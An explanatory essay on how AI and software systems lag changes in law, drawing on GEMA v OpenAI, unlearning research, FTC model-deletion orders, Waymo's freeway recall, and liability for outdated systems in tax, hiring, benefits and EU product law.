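Filters may not be enough if the model itself contains unlawful material. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies on 13 November 2024. A Munich court largely ruled in its favour over nine well-known songs on 11 November 2025 (dates from CMS's *GEMA v OpenAI*). ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests.

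The court found two separate infringements, displaying the lyrics to a user and having them in the model at all (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). It treated the memorised lyrics as a copy. The copyright exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data but not this copy. The judges had no direct way to read lyrics out of billions of weights, so they compared the songs in the training data with ChatGPT's answers. PwC's *LG München* reports that they thought the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

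OpenAI could stop the first infringement with a filter that checks each answer against the nine songs, but the second, memorisation, would continue. A good filter would also make memorisation harder to prove, because the court's evidence for it came from the kind of answers the filter would hide.

According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and not to store them on infrastructure in Germany. On that wording, OpenAI could perhaps comply by running the models abroad and filtering their answers, without removing anything from the weights. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court also granted damages and a right to information.

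The case is now before Munich's higher regional court, which could rule differently. A week before the Munich ruling, England's High Court held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model was not itself an infringing copy, because it didn't store the pictures it had learned from. If the German appeal judges take that view, a filter would be enough to comply.

OpenAI responded that the ruling concerned a limited set of lyrics and didn't affect the millions of people in Germany who use its products. It doesn't appear to have said whether it removed the lyrics from any model. By 13 February 2026, 94 days after the judgment, OpenAI had withdrawn the two models concerned, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, from ChatGPT as part of its normal replacement of old models. Commercial models are replaced so quickly that a disputed one may be withdrawn before an appeal ends, but the lyrics are all over the internet,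 so its successor may well have memorised them too.

### Why unlearning is difficult

Retraining the model from scratch without the lyrics would be the cleanest way to remove them, but it is expensive, and the developer would have to find every copy in the training data, including quotations in fan pages and reviews. Researchers have therefore developed "unlearning" methods, which train an existing model a little more so that it stops producing certain material but otherwise behaves as before.

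Making a model unlearn a song's lyrics conflicts with preserving its other abilities. The weights that help produce the lyrics also help with ordinary German, so a developer has to keep the changes small. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that the changes can be so small that quantization, which rounds a model's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware, erases them. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.412 to 0.427, both values round to 0.4 at one decimal place. With unlearning methods designed to protect a model's other abilities, models still had an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% after rounding to four bits per weight.

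More training can also bring the material back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. The models' accuracy on the remaining facts, which they couldn't have inferred from the retrained ones, returned to 88% of its original level. The knowledge had evidently stayed in the weights, and unlearning had mostly stopped the models from using it.

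Leaving material out of the training data works better than adding safeguards afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the data used to train models with 6.9 billion weights. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the subject through 10,000 steps of training on 300 million words or word fragments, far longer than models with safeguards added afterwards, and their other abilities didn't suffer. But the models were small, and they could still use the missing information if someone supplied it in the prompt. Similarly, a model trained without a song's lyrics could find them through web search and print them.

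A court that orders a company to remove something from a model therefore needs to decide what would prove the removal. If a few hundred requests for the lyrics fail, that shows the company has obeyed a ban on output, but it is weak evidence that the model no longer stores them. The Munich court held the company responsible for both storage and output.

### Orders to delete the model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has avoided this difficulty in several cases by ordering companies to delete the whole model. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to train face recognition, which it sold to businesses. NBC News exposed this in 2019, as Sorenson recounts. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users by promising to apply face recognition only if they turned it on. According to EPIC's *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal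 Data* (2021), people in some places, including Illinois and Texas, did get that choice, so the company could evidently vary the feature by region.

The FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum in January 2021 and made it final that May. The company had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, the face data of users who hadn't consented, and every model "developed in whole or in part" with such data (Haislmaier and Sudentas, 2021, discuss this definition). This included models trained mostly on lawful pictures if any of the users' face data had contributed to them. Everalbum had 90 days from the final order to delete the models.

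By then Everalbum had closed the app and renamed itself Paravision, and it said its newest face recognition model didn't use Ever customers' data. It therefore stayed in the same business. The deleted models had been on the market while journalists and the FTC investigated, and the order didn't require the company to give up what it had earned from them.

Later orders followed the same pattern. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete models built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete its images and the models developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same, after its face recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. None of these orders concerned a large language model.

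Deletion orders give companies a strong reason to check their data before training, but they hurt small companies most. LexBlog argued in 2021 that a large firm could absorb the loss and rebuild a model in days or weeks. That is no longer true of the biggest language models. If the FTC ordered a developer to delete one because of a small share of its data, millions of customers would lose a service they relied on. A regulator might well accept a filter instead to avoid that disruption.

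### Copies that nobody can update

All of these remedies depend on the company still controlling the model. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. Those copies don't connect to the developer, who usually has no list of the people who have them. The developer can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to switch, and users who want the forbidden material will keep the old one.

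In August 2024 Runway removed an image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the sharing site Hugging Face. Other people had kept copies, and the same file was soon available there again. Filters and system instructions are no more effective, because they are separate from the weights and the user can leave them out. Further training by the developer before release helps a little, but the user can train the model again, as Deeb and Roger did to recover the unlearned facts. Filtering the data before training is the most durable protection, but it must be done before anyone knows what a later law will forbid.

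The law can still reach people who use the copies. Illinois's therapy law applies to anyone who offers the service in the state, whoever made the model. The Munich court's reasoning may also apply beyond its order, because if memorised lyrics are a copy, a company that stores an open-weight model containing them on a German server might be infringing too. But enforcing the law against thousands of separate users is slow, and many of them are private individuals.

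### Driverless cars

A fleet of driverless cars is the opposite case, because one company runs every car. Waymo's cars drive with trained models and other software, and the company can send an update to all of them. A fleet like this should be the easiest kind of AI to make comply with an order, and it is when the order requires switching something off.

In early November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported. The order became public six days later, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five markets where it offered them, including those outside California, according to Potter's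 *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Fixing the behaviour has taken much longer. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents. It updated the software and was about to return at the end of July (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). Yet its recall documents list 11 new closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's cars and that for now the remedy is to keep them off freeways. The DMV will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

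For another fault, in how its cars respond to police hand signals, Waymo finished the update on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. But an update can reach every car overnight without changing how the cars drive. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), federal investigators are examining whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, and most of the violations came after Waymo had said the fix was in place.

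California wrote new rules for driverless cars in April 2026. Since 1 July, police officers have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when one of these cars breaks a traffic law. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer thought the driving dangerous. The notice carries no fine, but the safety researcher Phil Koopman told ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a ticket for a few hundred dollars would mean little to a big company anyway, and that what matters is how the information is used. The DMV can use it to restrict or suspend a permit, which is a much more serious threat than a small fine.

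Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars by sending an electronic message. The companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Few rules reach a deployed system that fast. This one can because it arrives as data that the car's software can already use.

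The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to certify that it will make any necessary update available "by the effective date" of a change in the state's vehicle code or a local ordinance. A car that belongs to someone else may not drive itself until it has installed the updates the manufacturer has released, so an owner who ignores them can't keep using the outdated system. But if the manufacturer is late and has released nothing, there is no update to install, and this clause doesn't stop the car.

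Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a continuing standard instead of a deadline. The government can authorise a vehicle only if the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally in specified places and conditions, and a company must take responsibility for making sure it continues to do so. When traffic law changes, a car that follows the old rule may no longer be driving legally, so the company has to update it or risk losing the authorisation. The Act also lets ministers require local authorities to supply digital information about their traffic orders, such as new speed limits, so that companies don't have to find them in council notices. Ministers planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, and much of the detail depends on regulations.

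### Does blocking count as compliance?

Companies have a straightforward case that blocking a service is enough to comply. A law that forbids offering a service in Illinois requires only that a company stop offering it there. Blocking also protects people immediately, while a rushed repair may make things worse. For example, keeping Waymo's cars off freeways keeps them out of closed freeway lanes. Regulators also can't easily object when a company leaves a market, because no general rule requires it to sell there.

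Critics reply that a block can comply with the order without achieving its purpose. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* points out that people will keep asking general chatbots for help. Someone who loses access to Ash may turn to a product that wasn't designed for mental health. Companies can also use a block to pressure lawmakers, because users tend to blame the government when a popular service disappears. Meanwhile, the company keeps running the same model everywhere else.

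Whether blocking users is enough depends on whom the rule protects. If it protects users, as the Illinois law does, blocking them complies with it, even if some of them wanted the service. If it protects people whose work or personal data went into the model, blocking users does very little for them. When ChatGPT was blocked only in Italy, an Italian about whom it had produced false claims was no better off, because people elsewhere could still read them. GEMA's songwriters would be in the same position if OpenAI blocked users in Germany but left the lyrics in a model available elsewhere, although a German court has limited power to do anything about that.

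The Italian regulator sensibly accepted the block as a stopgap, listed the changes it wanted and set a deadline for them. OpenAI made most of them within a month, but the regulator had to settle for erasure where people had a legal right to correction, because OpenAI couldn't correct what its model had learned.

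## Who is liable when a system lags the law

By the time an organisation updates or withdraws a system, someone may have lost or been refused a benefit, a loan or a job because the system applied the old rule. That person bears the loss unless a law or a contract shifts it to the deployer that used the system, the provider that made it, or the state.

### The person affected

People who use software to meet their own legal duties stay responsible for the result. An American who underpays tax owes the missing tax however the mistake arose. The IRS may also add a 20% penalty, which the taxpayer can avoid by showing reasonable cause and good faith.

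Michael Bunney prepared his 1993 tax return with tax software. He left out a $64,054 gain on the sale of his home and deducted the $11,000 price of a horse, among other mistakes. He blamed the complicated form and pointed out that he had used software. In *Michael G. Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court upheld the penalty on the errors he had conceded, reasoning that tax software is "only as good as the information one inputs into it."

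Judges have quoted that sentence ever since. In 2010 the US Tax Court accepted that a couple named Lam had confused capital losses with ordinary expenses in good faith while using TurboTax, but still upheld the penalty, partly because they hadn't consulted a professional or the IRS website. The main exception is for small slips. In *Olsen v. Comm'r*, from the same court, a man escaped the penalty after making an isolated error in copying figures into the software.

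None of these taxpayers showed that the program itself applied the wrong law. JD Supra's *The Case Against Do It Yourself Tax* holds the user responsible unless there is evidence of a programming flaw or a specific error in the program's instructions. A taxpayer who can prove that the program still contained last year's rate should therefore have a much better case against the penalty. In *The TurboTax Defense*, Mock and Shurtz argue that the courts have missed an opportunity to clarify when relying on software is reasonable, and that the Treasury should write detailed rules.

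Software makers' guarantees fill some of the gap. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, promises to pay the penalty and interest if a calculation error in its program causes them, but not the tax. Suppose an outdated rate makes someone underpay by $1,000 and the IRS adds a $200 penalty. Intuit would pay the $200 and any interest, and the customer would pay the $1,000 they owed anyway. That is fair, but the guarantee doesn't cover customers' own errors, such as typing in the wrong figure.

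People who never chose the software can also pay for its mistakes. If a benefit limit falls and the agency's system keeps using the old one, the agency will overpay some claimants and may later ask for the money back. Britain can recover an overpayment of Universal Credit even when an official error caused it. Australia generally waives a debt that arose solely from its own administrative error if the person received the money in good faith. The Australian rule is better because a claimant is even less likely than the agency to notice that the system is out of date.

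### The deployer

The law a system applies binds its deployer directly, so an employer or agency usually can't defend a wrong decision by saying that its software made it. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut has made this explicit for hiring. Since October 2026, employers there can't use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

The deployer also has to check what its software produces. A car auction company in the United States had to report large cash payments to the IRS on Form 8300. It recorded 212 of these forms in 2014, but its software prepared only 116 in 2016. The company said it believed the software was working because it produced some returns. In 2025 the Tax Court upheld the penalties, holding that the company should have noticed something was wrong (Ling, *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information reporting failures*).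 Comparing counts like this could also catch some lags. If a legislature raises an income limit by 10% and the number of approvals doesn't change, somebody should find out why.

A deployer that has paid for a mistake can try to recover the money from its vendor, but software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses. Many contracts also don't say who must pay for updates when the law changes. A buyer can ask for a clause requiring the vendor to update the system by the date a legal change takes effect, but a small employer buying a standard subscription has little power to negotiate one.

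### The provider

In the EU, people injured by a product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, expressly extends this rule to software. Its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers (DataGuidance, 2024).

The directive covers products that first reach the market or enter service on or after 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", and the old 1985 directive continued to apply only to products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched that day. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

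Suppose a country changes its traffic law on 1 March 2027, so that drivers must stop for people waiting at a crossing as well as people already on it. A driverless car sold in January still follows the old rule in April and hits a woman who has stepped out in front of it. Her claim would proceed roughly as follows:

1. She must prove her injury, a defect and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume a defect or a link that she has shown to be likely.
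2. The manufacturer would normally have a defence if the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the car. In January the car followed the law correctly.
3. The manufacturer loses that defence if the defect comes from the lack of an update needed to keep the car safe, and supplying one was within its control. Having the ability to send updates is enough for control.
4. The manufacturer can also escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. That would be hard to argue about a published traffic law.
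5. If she wins, she can recover her resulting financial losses, such as lost wages. The manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to her.

The directive therefore gives manufacturers a strong reason to follow changes in safety law for as long as they can update their products. But they don't have to match every improvement, since a product isn't defective merely because a better version exists.

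Most of the losses described so far would fall outside the directive. It covers death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the person doesn't use for work. A wrongly refused benefit or loan is none of these. There may be a narrow exception, because injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. Someone who developed severe depression after losing a benefit could try to claim, but would still have to persuade a court that a benefits program with the wrong income limit was unsafe, which would be an unusual use of the word.

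In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier for people suing over harm from AI, including discrimination, to obtain evidence and prove that the AI caused the harm. They would still have had to show fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People wrongly refused a loan must rely on national law or on data protection law, which the Product Liability Directive leaves intact.

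American courts are considering a different way to hold the provider liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers that used its screening tools. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with those employers and was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection within an hour.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) proceed. She held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated one of its traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether the vendor does this with people or software. She asked Workday about a vendor whose tool secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so they couldn't be liable for intentional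 discrimination, and it seemed that nobody would be liable for it unless the law reached the vendor.

Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that, under the court's rulings, an employer can't blame Workday for criteria the employer set there, just as an employer that sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet can't blame the spreadsheet's maker. Whether a criterion came from the employer or the vendor would also matter when a system lags the law. Suppose a state banned employers from considering the year an applicant graduated. If the vendor's trained model kept using it, applicants could try to sue the vendor. If a recruiter had set a filter for recent graduates and forgotten to remove it, the employer would be responsible.

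In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday is liable for its own conduct under that law, whether or not its customers are liable. In July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360.

The court hasn't decided whether the tools discriminate. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people, and that applicants reported the same results whether or not the employer had switched the AI features on. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

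Those arguments may be right, but the applicants have had trouble getting the evidence to answer them. According to Strydom, the court found that Workday's customers control the data about applicants, and that Workday can keep its bias tests of one tool private because its lawyers used them to give legal advice. Someone suing over an outdated model would face the same problem, with the model at one company and the records of its decisions at hundreds of others.

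### The state

When a public agency deploys the system, a person affected by a wrong decision can usually appeal and have it corrected. Getting compensation for the harm the decision caused in the meantime is much harder.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency looked for fraud with a program called MiDAS, which ran on hand-coded rules. If a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, the program sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no answer came in time, it could issue a fraud finding without any official reviewing the case. Penalties reached four times the disputed benefit, and the state collected them from people's wages and tax refunds. A later review of about 22,000 fully automated findings showed that 93% were wrong.

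In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four to three that the people affected could seek damages from the state for violating their due process rights under the state constitution. The majority held that courts could award damages unless the constitution left enforcement to the legislature or the legislature had provided another adequate remedy. The dissenters thought only the legislature should create such a claim. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022.

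*Bauserman* matters because a refund doesn't compensate someone who went bankrupt while waiting for it. The ruling would help only some people harmed by a lag, though. MiDAS took people's money without a fair procedure. But an agency that applies last year's income limit, gives proper notice and hears appeals has made a legal error and probably hasn't violated due process.

Claimants elsewhere face higher barriers. The US Supreme Court held in *Will v. Michigan Department of State Police* (1989) that people can't use the main federal civil rights statute to sue a state for damages. They can sue individual officials, but those officials are generally immune unless they violated a clearly established right. In *Egbert v. Boule*, decided seven weeks before *Bauserman*, the Supreme Court told federal courts to leave new damages claims against federal officers to Congress in almost all cases.

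In England, a person affected by an unlawful decision can get damages only by also showing something else, such as negligence, deliberate abuse of power or a breach of human rights. An EU country that breaks EU law must compensate people for their losses, but only if the rule gives rights to individuals, the breach is sufficiently serious and it directly caused the loss. Other people depend on schemes that the government sets up afterwards, as happened after Australia's benefit cancellations.

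These limits have some justification, since damages come from the same public money as benefits, and officials who fear lawsuits may become too cautious. But if an agency owes only what it should have paid, a delay costs it almost nothing, and it saves money whenever a victim fails to claim.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a ministry tells local agencies to average applicants' wages over the year. The applicant who earns 461.55 a week is then just over the income limit, so the agencies' software pays her nothing. Three years later, a court rules that the agencies should have counted the wages she received in each month, which would have qualified her for about 24 of the 36 months.

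The claimant argues that if a retroactive ruling settles what the statute always meant, the agency has kept 24 months of her money. The agency can reply that it followed official guidance and that monitoring could not have revealed the error. The vendor can reply that it built what the agency ordered.

Governments have dealt with this situation in opposite ways. In January 2014, the US Tax Court held in *Bobrow v. Commissioner* (2014) that a person could make only one tax-free rollover a year between retirement accounts (withdrawing the money and redepositing it within 60 days). The couple in the case faced $51,298 in tax and a $10,260 penalty. The IRS's own publication had told people that the limit applied to each account separately, as the agency's *Application of One-Per-Year Limit on IRA Rollovers* (2014) acknowledges. To give the firms that run the accounts time to change how they processed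 rollovers, the IRS promised in *Announcement 2014-15* (2014) not to apply the ruling to withdrawals before 2015, which protected everyone else who had followed the old guidance.

British benefit law protects the government instead. Under the Social Security Act 1998, when a court finds that officials have misread the law, other claimants can generally receive the corrected benefit only from the date of the ruling. The woman would get nothing for the three years. This keeps the cost of a ruling predictable, but people on low incomes lose money because of the ministry's mistake.

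She should get her arrears, within the ordinary time limits for claims, and the ministry that wrote the guidance should fund them. Nobody should pay a penalty. *Bunney* supports this last point. The Tax Court cancelled the penalty on the half of a taxpayer's retirement withdrawals that he had argued was not taxable to him, because the question was new and the IRS had previously interpreted the statute differently.

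In the next case, a vendor announces in January that it will stop updating a credit-scoring program at the end of the year. A small lender keeps using the program after that. The following spring, a new law bans lenders from considering an applicant's address, but the program still uses the address to calculate scores.

The lender had more than a year to find a replacement, and nothing forced it to keep scoring people after the ban. But it can't change the model, and the vendor may have made it hard to move its records to another product. The vendor can answer that it promised support only until December, and that a company can't maintain every old product forever.

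The lender should be responsible to the applicants, because it knew no more updates were coming. It would have a good claim against the vendor if the vendor had promised longer support or hidden the end date. A buyer can reduce the risk by having a third party hold a copy of the code and release it if support ends. With a trained model, the buyer would also need the training data and someone able to retrain it.

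The answer could change if the product were a driverless shuttle and its outdated software injured someone. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer has control if it can supply an update, regardless of what it promised customers. It might therefore be liable even after official support had ended. If it had closed the necessary systems or lost the staff who understood the code, a court would have to decide whether it could still supply an update.

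In the last case, the deployer acts promptly. The legislature raises the monthly income limit from 2,000 to 2,200 with three months' notice. The agency asks its vendor for the change the same day, and the vendor says it will take a year. The system will therefore lag the law by nine months.

The agency can show that it monitored the law and acted at once. It can't write the code itself, and as with Medicaid change orders, no competitor could take over in time. The vendor can say that a year is an honest estimate because other customers are waiting for changes too. The applicants will point out that they had no part in choosing the vendor or signing a contract that set no deadline for legal updates.

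At 10 wrong refusals a day, the program will refuse 2,700 people whom the new law entitles to the benefit. The agency's staff could also decide by hand each case the program refuses where the applicant's income is between 2,000 and 2,200. At half an hour each, that is five hours of work a day. The agency should be liable if it doesn't do this, however slow the vendor is. Whether it can recover the cost of the extra staff from the vendor depends on the contract and on whether the vendor's work needed a year.

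### Strict liability or a reasonable time to update?

Under strict liability, the deployer pays for every wrong decision from the date the new law takes effect, even if it updated the system as fast as anyone could. The alternative is to give the deployer a reasonable time to update the system and hold it liable only for wrong decisions made after that.

Suppose each wrongly refused person in the invented benefit loses 600, so a lag costs applicants 6,000 a day. The agency can update slowly and cheaply or pay for a faster change:

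| Update finished | Cost of the work | Benefits wrongly withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the effective date | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
| 30 days late | 200,000 | 180,000 | 380,000 |
| 90 days late | 50,000 | 540,000 | 590,000 |

If the agency is strictly liable, it bears the total cost and has a reason to choose 30 days, the cheapest option overall. If a court allows a reasonable time of 90 days, the agency pays only 50,000 by taking all 90, and the applicants lose 540,000. If the court allows 30 days, the agency chooses 30, because waiting until day 90 would cost it 50,000 plus 60 × 6,000, or 410,000. Both rules can therefore lead the agency to choose 30 days, but under a reasonable-time rule the applicants bear the 180,000 lost in those days, and the court has to set the right period. To do so, it would have to rely on cost estimates from the agency and its vendor, who both benefit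 from a longer period.

Under a reasonable-time rule, an agency's incentive to monitor changes in law depends on when the period starts. If it starts on the effective date, an agency that takes two months to notice the change has two fewer months to comply. If it starts when the agency learns of the change, the agency is safer not looking. A legislature that wants a reasonable-time rule should therefore never start the period at discovery. Strict liability avoids this problem and also spares claimants from having to prove what happened inside the agency.

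Strict liability has drawbacks. It can't improve monitoring when a court changes the law retroactively, because there was nothing to notice at the time. Vendors and small lenders may leave markets where the law changes often, or rush out updates that cause new errors. An agency that has to pay for wrongful refusals but not for wrongful approvals may approve doubtful cases to avoid liability. The arithmetic above also assumes that the people who decide how fast to update want to keep compensation payments low. In a public agency, compensation may come from a central fund rather than the budget of the team that runs the software.

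Under tax law, a taxpayer always owes the correct tax, and reasonable care affects only the penalty. This approach could work elsewhere. For example, an agency could always owe the correct benefit from the effective date, with interest, but pay penalties and further damages only if it took unreasonably long to apply the change. That time would be counted from the effective date or, for a retroactive ruling, from the judgment.

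This would still leave some people without full compensation. Someone who lost their home during a reasonable 30-day lag would get the missing benefit and interest, but not the cost of the eviction. It also works less well for jobs and loans, where there is no fixed sum to repay. By the time an employer corrects its software, it has probably hired someone else. For those decisions, a reasonable-time rule would often leave the applicant with nothing, so the case for strict liability is stronger.
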